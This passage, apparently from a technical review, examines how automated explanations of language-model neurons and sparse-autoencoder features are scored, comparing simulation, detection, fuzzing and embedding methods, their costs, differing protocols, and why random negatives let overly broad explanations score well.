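where p(x | z) is the probability that the model assigns to the passage after reading the explanation, and z̃ is a stand-in that is the same for every feature, "Various unrelated sentences". Subtracting the second term removes the effect of passages that are easy to predict under any description.

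Suppose the explanation is "text related to banking" and the passage describes a bank's branches. If the passage's log probability is −60 with the explanation and −64 with the stand-in, the information value is 4, so the explanation made the passage about 55 times more likely. A passage about frozen pizza might have a log probability of −70 with the explanation and −69 with the stand-in, which gives a value of −1. The prompt lists several descriptions, each followed by sentences that fit it, so that the model treats the test passage as another sentence on the list. Paulo and colleagues think their set-up could be improved, because surprisal agreed least with their other scores.

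Embedding scoring treats the explanation as a search query. An encoder, a model that turns a text into a single vector, processes each test passage and then the query, which is an instruction to retrieve related sentences followed by the explanation. Each passage's rating is the similarity between its vector and the query's. The encoder has 400 million parameters, and one with 7 billion did not give significantly better scores.

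Embedding scoring relies on similarity of meaning, so it works badly for features that respond to a particular word. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that fires on "plus", with an explanation about logical operators and conjunctions. The simulator correctly picked out "plus" in a sentence about installation costs, and the simulation score was 0.73. The embedding score was 0.43, because sentences that contain "plus" are not about conjunctions. Another feature, with an explanation about verbs and prepositions of movement or progression, showed the reverse pattern, with an embedding score of 0.74 and a simulation score of 0.04. Most of its activating passages mention movement, but the simulator chose the wrong words in them.

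### What each test costs

Detection and fuzzing were attractive largely because they are cheap. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes simulation as computationally expensive and notes that it needs fairly large models to give meaningful results. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features with 100 passages each, at the prices of the time:

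| Method | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

With the same model, all-at-once simulation costs about six times as much as detection, and token-by-token simulation costs about 32 times as much. Embedding scoring is cheaper than all three, at about $50 for 100,000 features.

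Paulo and colleagues think the fair cost comparison is between detection with Llama and simulation with Claude. The two models gave similar detection and fuzzing scores, but Claude's simulation scores were higher on average, so Llama seems good enough only for the simpler tests. All-at-once simulation with Claude costs about 54 times as much as detection with Llama. A researcher using a leading closed model would have had to pay for the token-by-token method, because the provider did not offer the prompt probabilities that the all-at-once method needs.

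Most of the input is repeated instructions and worked examples. Providers often charge less for repeated text, but the estimates leave out this discount. If the repeated text were free, the billed input would be about 5,100 tokens per feature for detection and about 17,400 for all-at-once simulation, and the gap would shrink to a little over three times.

The table also assumes the same number of passages for every method, but researchers use different numbers. Cost is proportional to the number of passages, so all-at-once simulation on the usual ten would cost about $360 with Llama. Detection on the 200 passages that Paulo and colleagues used in their experiments would cost about $1,180. Detection allows a much larger and more varied test for the same money, but the total cost isn't necessarily lower.

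A purpose-built simulator can make simulation cheaper. The one that Choi and colleagues fine-tuned for Llama's neurons cost about $23 in computing time per 100,000 explanations, though they used fewer passages per neuron and had to train the simulator first. The high cost of simulation comes partly from using a general-purpose model, which needs a long prompt to do the task.

### How current tools and papers run the tests

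EleutherAI's code is now a library called delphi. According to its documentation, the default pipeline records activations over ten million tokens and writes explanations with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B. The example command then runs detection scoring, but fuzzing, simulation, surprisal and embedding scoring are also available. A setting replaces randomly chosen passages where the feature is inactive with hard negatives. For each scorer, the library reports the number of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, along with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

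Neuronpedia users can score an explanation with EleutherAI's fuzzing method. Neuronpedia samples ten passages from each of ten groups sorted by activation strength, adds 100 passages where the feature doesn't activate, and reports balanced accuracy. The scoring model runs at a temperature of 0.7, which makes its choice of each token partly random, so the same explanation can get a somewhat different score on a second run.

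*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) applies a version of detection to whole sparse autoencoders (SAEs). GPT-4o mini writes explanations for 1,000 features from each SAE and judges the test passages, which takes about nine minutes per SAE on one graphics card. Each feature is tested on only 14 passages of 128 tokens. Two are the passages that activate it most strongly, two are sampled with a preference for strong activations, and ten are random. The score is plain accuracy.

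*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied SAEs that encode the average activation over a stretch of text instead of each token separately. Such a feature has one activation for the whole stretch, so fuzzing has no active tokens to mark, and a test on whole passages suits the feature better. The paper tested 1,000 features, each on four active and four inactive passages of 128 tokens, with the scorer at temperature zero. Its score is the harmonic mean of the share of active passages that the scorer accepts and the share of inactive passages that it rejects. *Sparse Transformer*, also from 2026, used ten active and ten inactive passages.

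These choices can affect the score as much as the explanation does. The table gives the scores of two imaginary scorers under each protocol. The "generous" one answers yes to every activating passage and to half of the non-activating ones, and the other always answers no.

| Protocol | Activating / silent passages | Score | Generous scorer | Always no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | 100 / 100 | accuracy | 0.75 | 0.50 |
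| Neuronpedia (fuzzing) | 100 / 100 | balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| delphi | assumed equal | F1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Karvonen and colleagues | 4 / 10 | accuracy | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 / 4 | harmonic mean | 0.67 | 0 |

Under the protocol of Karvonen and colleagues, a scorer that rejects every passage does better than one that accepts every passage, because ten of the 14 passages are random and the feature will be silent on nearly all of those. A useless explanation could therefore score 0.71 with a cautious scorer, whereas the same score under Neuronpedia's method would be well above chance. Small tests also give coarse scores. Under Wang and colleagues' protocol, each of the two rates can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

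Passage length also affects the difficulty. Paulo and colleagues show their explainer 32-token passages, a quarter as long as those in the other two protocols. If a feature were active on 0.1 percent of tokens, scattered independently, about 3 percent of 32-token passages would contain at least one activation, compared with 12 percent of 128-token passages. Real activations tend to cluster, which lowers both figures. A longer passage is also more likely to match the explanation by chance, particularly when the explanation names a common word.

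All this makes it risky to compare detection scores from different papers. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied the pipeline behind four metrics, including simulation, detection and fuzzing, on two models. They concluded that the scores do not reliably reflect stable properties of the features.

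## Scores measured across whole models

When OpenAI scored GPT-4's explanations of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, just over 1,000 explanations reached a simulation score of 0.8. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) puts this share at 0.33 percent. OpenAI reported that the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to understand many of the interesting ones.

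### Neuron scores in two models

The typical GPT-2 XL score is much closer to 0 than to 0.8. Choi and colleagues cite an OpenAI average of 0.151, and Chen's 2026 recomputation on 400 of the neurons gives 0.160. Atkinson and Feucht report 0.147 for layer 10 alone. At a score of 0.16, the simulated activations account for less than 3 percent of the variance in a neuron's real activations.

The scores of 0.160 and 0.147 come from top-and-random passages, a more lenient test than random passages. Atkinson and Feucht describe the scores on random passages as quite low. They also report that scores fall with depth in the network and "plummet" as the subject model gets larger. OpenAI suspected that both trends occur because later layers are harder to explain.

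Choi and colleagues used their fine-tuned simulator to score explanations of all the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL. They scored the explanations mostly on strongly activating passages. The most common score in a layer is usually near or above 0.5, compared with near 0 in OpenAI's results. The average score falls from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rises again, so it does not show the decline with depth found in GPT-2 XL. In layers 14 to 18 and 30 to 31, the scores have two peaks, one for neurons with good explanations and one for neurons with bad ones.

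The two surveys differ in simulator, text, explainer and number of attempts per neuron, and Choi and colleagues warn that such differences could account for the gap. The gap therefore does not show that Llama's neurons are easier to describe.

### Features against neurons

Early work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reported that features are easier to explain than neurons, but each group measured this differently. Cunningham and colleagues (2023) used simulation on top-and-random passages, where the first five features of one SAE scored between −0.11 and 0.57. In Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues (2023) showed the explainer passages from across the activation range, which changes what an explanation covers. Templeton and colleagues (2024) explained features of Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. According to *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*,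 they used a rubric, in which a model rates how relevant an explanation is to a passage and its activations. These ratings are not on the same scale as simulation scores, which are correlations.

Paulo and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, because they put features and neurons through the same pipeline. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and scored each one on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages. Neurons are at a disadvantage in this test because they are active on so much text, so the researchers also counted only the 32 or 256 most active neurons on each token and treated the rest as inactive. With 32, neurons are about as sparse as the features.

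| Subject model and units | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score | Middle half of detection scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.59–0.79 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.53–0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.52–0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.68–0.85 |
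| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 MLP features | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.64–0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50–0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.50–0.57 |

A random explanation gets 0.51 on both tests, so the explanations of Llama's neurons are barely better than random. In Gemma, a neuron at the top quartile (0.64) scores about the same as a feature at the bottom quartile (0.63). Making neurons sparser closes only a small part of the gap between neurons and features. The gap remains when the SAE is trained on the output of the MLP, the part of the layer that contains the neurons, so comparing different places in the network does not explain it.

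The table makes features look better than they are because the test needs 100 activating passages, which excludes the many features that seldom or never fired. A quarter of the tested features scored 0.63 or lower, so their explanations do not identify their passages very well.

Surveys from 2026 also report middling scores. Van der Ben and colleagues used Google's Gemini Flash to explain about 250 features of Pythia-160M, a small open model, and to score the explanations. The mean detection AUROC for telling strongly activating passages from random ones was between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections, including Wikipedia and computer code. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.76 for features of GPT-2. That range covers random features and those whose removal damages the model most, tested against both random and harder negatives.

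### Why the levels cannot be compared

Simulation scores all have the same formula, so they should be the easiest to compare across surveys. They still vary enormously.

| Survey | Units | Scorer | Test passages per unit | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 400 neurons, GPT-2 XL | GPT-4 | 5 strongest, 5 random | mean 0.160 |
| Chen | the same neurons | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | the same | mean 0.125 |
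| Chen | 49 features, GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5 activating at any strength, 5 random | mean 0.194 |
| Choi and colleagues | 100 neurons, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | fine-tuned simulator | 20 strongest, 5 random | mean 0.61 |
| Choi and colleagues | the same neurons | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | the same | mean 0.38 |
| Paulo and colleagues | 100 features, Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 70B | 100 across the range, 100 silent | median 0.29 |
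| van der Ben and colleagues | about 250 features, Pythia-160M | Gemini Flash | 32-token passages from four collections | mean 0.57–0.71 |

Paulo and colleagues found features easier to explain than neurons when they tested both together. The rows with Llama 3.1 70B as scorer show the reverse, 0.38 for neurons and 0.29 for features, probably because the test passages differed. Choi and colleagues tested mostly on the strongest activations, where a neuron tends to be most coherent, while Paulo and colleagues drew as many passages from the weakest decile as from the strongest.

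The features of Pythia-160M have simulation scores about twice those of the Gemma features, but their detection scores are lower than the Gemma features' 0.74. These scores can't be used to tell which model has the more explainable features, because one detection score is an AUROC and the other an accuracy, and the subject models, scorers and passages all differ. The scores of single features also vary between runs far more than these averages do.

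Comparisons within one survey are safer, because most of the set-up stays fixed. The evidence on why scores are low comes from such comparisons.

### Units that have no short description

A polysemantic neuron may not have an accurate one-sentence explanation, however good the explainer. Bills and colleagues tested this by looking for better units in the same layer. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and its activation can be explained and simulated like a single neuron's. As Atkinson and Feucht describe the procedure, it starts from a random direction and repeats two steps:

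1. GPT-4 explains the direction's activations and then simulates them from the explanation, which gives a list of predictions p.
2. With p held fixed, the researchers adjust the weights v to increase the correlation between p and the direction's true activations.

The second step works because the correlation is a smooth function of v when the predictions are held constant, so a standard optimiser can increase it by gradient ascent. In layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's own neurons. Only about 1.5 percent of neurons score above 0.718.

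The explainer and the simulator were the same in both cases, so much of the neurons' low score must come from using neurons as the unit to explain. But the procedure maximises the score itself, and a direction that is easy to describe may not be one that the network uses. The score of 0.718 is also little evidence of how many such directions a layer contains.

Other evidence also suggests that scores depend on the units being explained. OpenAI found that explanation scores improved when it trained models with different activation functions (the curve σ that turns a neuron's total input into its activation), though its announcement does not give the size of the gain. Choi and colleagues compared their automated explanations with a human expert's on 100 neurons and found that the two sets of scores were correlated, so neurons that were hard for the expert to explain also tended to be hard for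 the model.

One remedy is to allow several explanations per neuron. *NeuronScope* (2026) groups a polysemantic neuron's activating passages by concept and looks for the highest-scoring explanation of each group. Each explanation then has less to cover, so the method's scores measure performance on an easier task than OpenAI's did.

SAEs reduce the problem but do not remove it. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) say in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automatic explanations of features still tend to be too broad and do not account for polysemanticity.

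### Explainers that see only the strongest passages

Both neuron surveys gave the explainer only passages that strongly activated the neuron, and an explanation written from those passages can miss what the neuron does the rest of the time. Paulo and colleagues measured the effect of passage selection by keeping the features fixed and changing how they chose the 40 passages.

| Passages shown to the explainer | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
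|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random activating passages | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Equal numbers from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The difference is real but small, at two to four points, whereas features and neurons differ by 11 points or more. The medians do not show that explanations from the strongest passages are better at rejecting text that does not activate the feature but lose accuracy quickly on the weaker deciles. Their embedding scores are also slightly higher (0.70 against 0.68). Showing the explainer more passages raises the detection score from 0.71 with ten passages to 0.74 with 40, but the score is 0.73 with 60.

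This mismatch can't be the main reason GPT-2 XL's neurons score so low. Half of the passages in OpenAI's top-and-random test strongly activate the neuron, like those GPT-4 saw when it wrote the explanations, and the average score was still about 0.15. The mismatch is larger on random passages and could lower scores more there.

### Features that are better described by their outputs

Some units may have a simple effect on the model's output but no simple pattern in the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues call these output features. Their example, from a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, makes the model produce words associated with reputation. It activates where such a word is a likely continuation, and those contexts have little else in common. To describe them, an explainer would have to work out how the model predicted the word. The feature's detection score is 0.6.

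The researchers compared each feature's fuzzing score with a measure of how well an explanation predicts the effect of strengthening the feature. The correlation was slightly negative, so features with poor input explanations had somewhat clearer effects on average. This supports the idea that some features score low because they are easier to explain by their effects than by their inputs, but the correlation is too weak to account for more than a small part of the low scores.

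The pattern across layers also fits poorly with the idea that output features are a major cause of low scores. If they were, detection scores should fall towards the end of the network, because effects on the output are easier to explain in later layers. In Gemma, detection scores stay roughly level after the first few layers, and in Llama the neuron scores rise.

In *From Input to Output* (2026), an agent writes an interpretation with separate parts for a feature's inputs, outputs and function. The input part passes only if it covers at least 80 percent of activations and rejects at least 80 percent of near misses, and the same interpretation must also pass the other two tests. Requiring all three is reasonable, given that Huang and colleagues found little causal efficacy even in GPT-4's most confident explanations.

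### Stronger explainers, and more attempts

In 2023 OpenAI reported that average scores rose as the explainer became more capable, but that GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did. Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement with size as slow. In 2025 Paulo and colleagues found little difference between explanations written by a leading closed model, an open model and a person.

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
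|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

These are medians, and the human explained only 100 features. All the explainers except the smallest model tie on fuzzing and detection. Paulo and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a larger explainer tends to level off, though they add that Claude might have done better with a prompt designed for it.

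The simulation scores don't quite fit that conclusion. The human's median is 0.06 above Claude's, and the middle half of the human scores (0.32 to 0.39) overlaps Claude's (0.28 to 0.32) only at 0.32. OpenAI also used simulation when it found that people's explanations scored higher than GPT-4's. The two results may not conflict, since a person may be better at specifying which tokens matter and how much, and detection doesn't measure that.

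Choi and colleagues found the opposite, with automated explanations scoring higher than a human expert's. Across 100 neurons, the automated explanations averaged 0.61 and the expert's averaged 0.55, and the automated explanation scored higher on 75 neurons. With the prompted Llama 70B as simulator, which had not been trained on similar explanations, it scored higher on 65. The expert was the best of four annotators and could check each draft against the simulator and revise it. But the expert tried about three explanations per neuron, while the model tried 25 and kept the best.

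Scores depend heavily on how many explanations are tried for each neuron. For the neuron that responds to the letters "ab", the five candidates that Choi and colleagues print scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86, so one picked at random would score 0.25 on average. A pipeline that wrote a single explanation would probably have classed this neuron as unexplainable, although a short and accurate description exists. In any survey with one attempt per unit, some of the low scores must have the same cause.

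The gain from extra attempts shrinks quickly. Choi and colleagues found that the average best score follows a power law in the number of candidate explanations and levels off at a limit. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on the best of 50 candidates for each of 2,000 neurons raised that limit, and 50 attempts by the tuned model matched 150 by the original. Asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered the scores, perhaps because the candidates became less varied. Paulo and colleagues, who wrote one explanation per feature, found that step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference.

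Revision is a more directed kind of search. OpenAI asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to its own explanation, ran them through the subject model, and had GPT-4 revise the explanation based on the activations. For the label "the word stop", a counterexample might be a sentence about a bus stop. If the neuron does not activate on that sentence, the explanation needs narrowing. OpenAI says that revision raised scores but gives no figures in the announcement. Ma and colleagues do something similar for features, choosing sentences that are close to the activating ones but do not activate the feature. These sentences are useful because a random sentence will rarely reveal that a label is slightly too broad.

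Another option is to train an explainer for this task. *SAEExplainer* (2026) starts from the instruction-tuned version of the subject model, whose internal vectors have the same length as the SAE's directions. It treats Neuronpedia's explanations, which still come from a descendant of OpenAI's 2023 method, as the state-of-the-art baseline.

### Stronger scorers, and the models of 2026

A weak scorer can also make a good explanation look bad. Paulo and colleagues gave the same explanations to three scorers. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same median on fuzzing (0.76). Llama 3.1 70B was slightly ahead on detection (0.74 against 0.72), and Claude was ahead on simulation (0.33 against 0.29). Llama 3.1 8B did worse on all three tests, with 0.70 on fuzzing, 0.70 on detection and 0.26 on simulation. The medians and quartiles of its fuzzing and detection scores are identical to those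 in the comparison of explainers, so both sets may come from a single run, and it is unclear whether the drop came from using the model as explainer or as scorer.

A trained simulator changes the scores much more than this, raising them from 0.38 to 0.61 on Choi and colleagues' explanations, though part of that gain may be unrelated to the explanations.

Evidence from 2026 is limited. In Chen's comparison of scorers, Jev, introduced in September 2026, scored 0.197 to GPT-4's 0.160 and was ahead on 256 of the 400 neurons. About three quarters of that gain came from predicting more activity in the right passages, and the rest came from picking the right tokens within them. Even Jev's score corresponds to less than 4 percent of the variance for a typical neuron. Chen did not run any current closed language model as a simulator, so the comparison does not show what the strongest models of 2026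 would score.

*C²R* (2026), a paper on a new way of training SAEs, ran detection-style tests with GPT-5-mini as the judge, then repeated the scoring with the larger GPT-5. The two models' scores correlated at between 0.81 and 0.94, depending on the SAE. This suggests that the choice between these judges has little effect on the ranking, but the correlation would be just as high if GPT-5 had scored every feature ten points higher.

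Newer models have not clearly raised the scores. The large recorded improvements came from changing the unit being explained, training the simulator, or trying many explanations and keeping the best. A direct test would have a 2026 frontier model explain and simulate the same 400 GPT-2 XL neurons on OpenAI's original passages, where the score to beat is 0.160. This would cost little by current standards.

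## Why broad explanations score well

Scoring tests seldom penalise an explanation for being too broad, because they rarely include text that fits the explanation but doesn't activate the neuron or feature. EleutherAI's feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" shows how large this effect can be.

### The "stop" feature in a million passages

Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 passages contain the word "stop", and that the feature activates on the 100 where "stop" follows "don't" or "won't". A scorer that takes the explanation "the word stop" literally accepts all 1,000. It catches every activating passage, so recall is 1. Only 100 of the passages it accepts activate the feature, so precision is 0.1.

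The 900 mistakes barely lower balanced accuracy. The scorer is right on all 100 activating passages and on 999,000 of the 999,900 others, for accuracies of 1 and 0.9991, which average 0.9995. If the only non-activating passages (negatives) in the test were the 900 that contain "stop", the scorer would get them all wrong, and balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

The table also includes an explanation that is too narrow. Its row is based on the assumption that "stop" follows "don't" in 60 of the 100 activating passages and "won't" in the other 40.

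| Explanation | Recall | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy, all passages | Balanced accuracy, only "stop" negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word stop" | 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.9995 | 0.50 |
| "stop after don't" | 0.60 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "stop after don't or won't" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Over the whole collection, the broad explanation scores almost as high as the correct one on balanced accuracy and far higher than the narrow one, but it has by far the lowest F1. Someone who wants to find every passage where the feature might be active loses little by using the broad explanation, but will be wrong about nine in ten of the passages containing "stop" if they conclude that the model has a feature for that word.

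### Why random negatives miss the error

A detection test with 100 activating and 100 random silent passages is no stricter than one that uses the full collection. A random silent passage has a 0.09 percent chance of containing "stop", so about 91 percent of such tests would include no silent passage with that word, and the broad explanation would get a perfect score on them, including a perfect F1. The F1 of 0.18 in the table depends on activating passages being as rare in the test as they are in real text, and a half-and-half sample makes them 5,000 times more common.

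Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own method. Passages that don't activate a feature are so diverse that a random sample of them can't show whether the feature responds to a token everywhere or only in a certain context. The researchers expect the problem to grow with larger SAEs, whose features are rarer and more specific.

A short formula shows the effect of rarity. Let q be the share of passages that activate the unit, and suppose an explanation covers all of them but covers j times as many passages in total. Its precision is 1/j, and

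balanced accuracy = 1 − (j − 1)q / 2(1 − q)

With j = 10, as in the "stop" example, balanced accuracy is 0.9995 for a unit that activates on one passage in 10,000, 0.95 for one in 100, and 0.76 for one in 20. The explanation is equally bad in all three cases, but its score drops noticeably only when the unit is common.

This bias affects comparisons between units that fire at different rates. SAE features fire less often than neurons, so the test penalizes a broad explanation of a feature less. Paulo and colleagues counted only the 32 most active neurons on each token, which removes only some of the features' advantage. A layer has far fewer neurons than the 131,000 features in their comparison, so the average neuron still fired more often than the average feature. The same bias may explain part of why their larger Gemma SAE scored higher than the smaller one, since features in the larger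 SAE tend to fire less often.

Simulation has the same weakness. EleutherAI points out that a simulator given the broad explanation could mark "stop" wherever it appears and still get a high correlation. In a top-and-random test, the strongest passages all contain a "stop" that activates the feature, and the random ones almost certainly contain none. The score drops only if a strong passage also contains a "stop" that does not activate the feature, like the last word of "don't stop at the bus stop". Few passages would contain both.

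### Explanations that are too narrow

An explainer that sees only a unit's strongest activations tends to write explanations that are too narrow, as Paulo and colleagues showed when they compared sampling methods. EleutherAI got the same result and found it unsurprising, since an explainer that sees an even sample of activations works from the same kind of text that the test contains.

Explanations written from the whole range also lost some accuracy towards the weakest deciles, but less than those written from the strongest passages. A narrow explanation can miss many activating passages. For the earlier "buffer" feature, the explanation that left out "buff" and "Buffy" scored 0.74 on detection, so if the scorer rejected all 100 silent passages, it accepted only 48 of the 100 activating ones.

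Researchers commonly write an explanation from the passages that activate a feature most strongly, then test it on more such passages. This hides the activating text that the explanation misses, and adding random passages doesn't show whether it is too broad. An explanation can have both faults. For example, "the concept of a buffer" misses "Buffy" and may also cover many mentions of buffers that don't activate the feature.

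### Which metrics notice

Oikarinen and colleagues studied these errors as a property of the metric, independent of the scorer. They describe every evaluation as comparing a unit's activation on each input with whether the concept named by the explanation is present in that input. The common practice of showing people the inputs that most strongly activate a unit and asking whether the explanation fits is equivalent to measuring recall, because nobody checks the other inputs.

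In one example, a neuron that detects pets activates on pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs where both the concept and the activation are present, divided by the number where at least one is.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
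| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't separate "pet" from "animal", and precision can't separate "pet" from "dog" or "cat". IoU gives its highest score to "pet" alone.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. Both start with a unit, its correct concept, and a list of the inputs where that concept is present.

- The missing labels test deletes a random half of those inputs from the list, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow.
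- The extra labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, which imitates an explanation that is too broad.

A metric should give the altered list a lower score than the original. The researchers tested metrics on real units from vision and language models and on ideal simulated units, and counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A metric passed if this happened more than 90 percent of the time in every setting.

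They then tested the metrics on neurons whose function was known, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. They used each metric to score these neurons paired with their correct labels and with wrong ones, and measured how consistently the correct pairs scored higher. A perfect metric gets 1 on this check, and guessing gets about 0.

| Metric | Noticed missing labels | Noticed extra labels | Ranking of known neurons |
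|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| F1 and IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |

The percentages are for real units, and the first four rows list the five metrics that passed. Cosine similarity is the correlation without subtracting the averages. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is drawn by varying the scorer's threshold for accepting a passage.

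Most of the failures occur because the units are rarely active. If a perfect explanation of an ideal unit is changed to mark twice as many inputs as active, precision falls to 0.5 however rare the unit is, so F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 and IoU to 0.5. Balanced accuracy falls by q / (2(1 − q)), which is the earlier formula with j = 2. This drop is 0.056 for a unit active on a tenth of the inputs, and it is below the 0.001 threshold for a unit active on fewer than about one in 500. On ideal units active on more than 10 percent of inputs, every metric except recall passed the extra labels test.

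Adding random labels only crudely imitates a broad explanation, because a real one adds related inputs, such as bears to a set of pets. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test with real broader categories and got essentially the same results. They consider passing necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable. Cosine similarity, for example, passes both tests but is very sensitive to a unit's average activation. The tests also use ground-truth labels, so they do not measure the errors a language model makes when it decides whether a passage fits an explanation.

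The ranking of known neurons only partly supports the pass mark. Balanced accuracy fails the extra labels test but does almost as well as F1 on this ranking (0.80 against 0.81), probably because most of the wrong labels were unrelated to the neuron rather than slightly too broad, so almost any metric could reject them. The clearest result is for correlation, which drops from 0.88 to 0.66 when the researchers compute it on top-and-random samples.

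### Why the correlation fails on a top-and-random sample

The correlation formula is identical in both cases, and only the sample changes. For yes-or-no predictions and activations, with every activating passage accepted, the formula simplifies to

r = √(precision × share of silent passages rejected)

On the million passages, "the word stop" is so broad that the scorer wrongly accepts nine passages for every one it accepts correctly, which lowers the correlation to √(0.1 × 0.9991), or 0.32. A top-and-random sample takes half its passages from the strongest activations and the rest at random. Because a random passage seldom contains "stop", the scorer wrongly accepts only about one passage in the sample for every 1,100 it accepts correctly. Precision within the sample is then nearly 1, and so is the correlation.

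Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 inputs from the strongest 0.2 percent of activations and 25 at random. They say oversampling strong activations makes the correlation behave more like recall. They also think this is why Huang and colleagues found relatively low F1 scores for some GPT-4 explanations with very high simulation scores.

Anthropic's early work on SAE features scored explanations by rank correlation on a mix of top-activating and random samples, a method that fails both tests. Rank correlation fails even on the full data, because the score depends largely on the many inputs where the unit is inactive and the concept is absent.

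Computing the correlation on ordinary text in its natural proportions would remedy this, but it is very expensive for rare units. At the prices Paulo and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 70B, all-at-once simulation of one feature on a million passages would cost about $360, and detection on the same passages about $59.

Reweighting a small sample doesn't help much either. If 100 random passages represented the 999,900 silent ones, each would count as about 10,000. The estimated precision would be 0.01 if one of them contained "stop" and 1 if none did, both far from the true value of 0.1.

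### Negatives taken from similar features

A method that takes less compute is to test a broad explanation on hard negatives, which are passages that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. In 2024, EleutherAI tried taking them from a feature's neighbours, the features whose directions in the SAE's decoder (the part that rebuilds the activation) are most similar to its own. For example, the "stop" feature might have a neighbour that fires on bus stops. EleutherAI put the results in an appendix because it had not fully accounted for neighbours that fire together.

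*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* scored each feature's explanation on up to 50 activating examples and up to 50 random silent ones, then scored it again after replacing the random ones with silent examples on which a similar feature fires. The table shows the average AUROC for 100 randomly chosen features in each of four subject models, with Qwen writing the explanations and Mistral scoring them.

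| Subject model | Random negatives | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 |
| Average of all eight models tested | 0.792 | 0.677 |

Scores fall by 0.115 on average, so more than a third of the explanations' margin over chance came from easy negatives. When the two models swap roles, the average falls from 0.757 to 0.679. The explanations still do better than chance, so they contain some information that separates a feature from its neighbours.

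The hard negatives also change the comparison between subject models. Features of Gemma-2-9B score 0.08 higher than those of GPT-2 against random negatives, but the two score equally against hard ones. A researcher who had only the scores against random negatives would have concluded that the larger model's features had better explanations.

Hard negatives don't always lower the score. With Mistral as explainer, the score rose from 0.586 to 0.625 for the Qwen-2.5-7B features whose removal harms the model most. Even when a neighbouring feature has a similar decoder direction, its text may not contain what the explanation mentions. Ma and colleagues instead select negatives by sentence similarity, which tests more directly whether the explanation is too broad.

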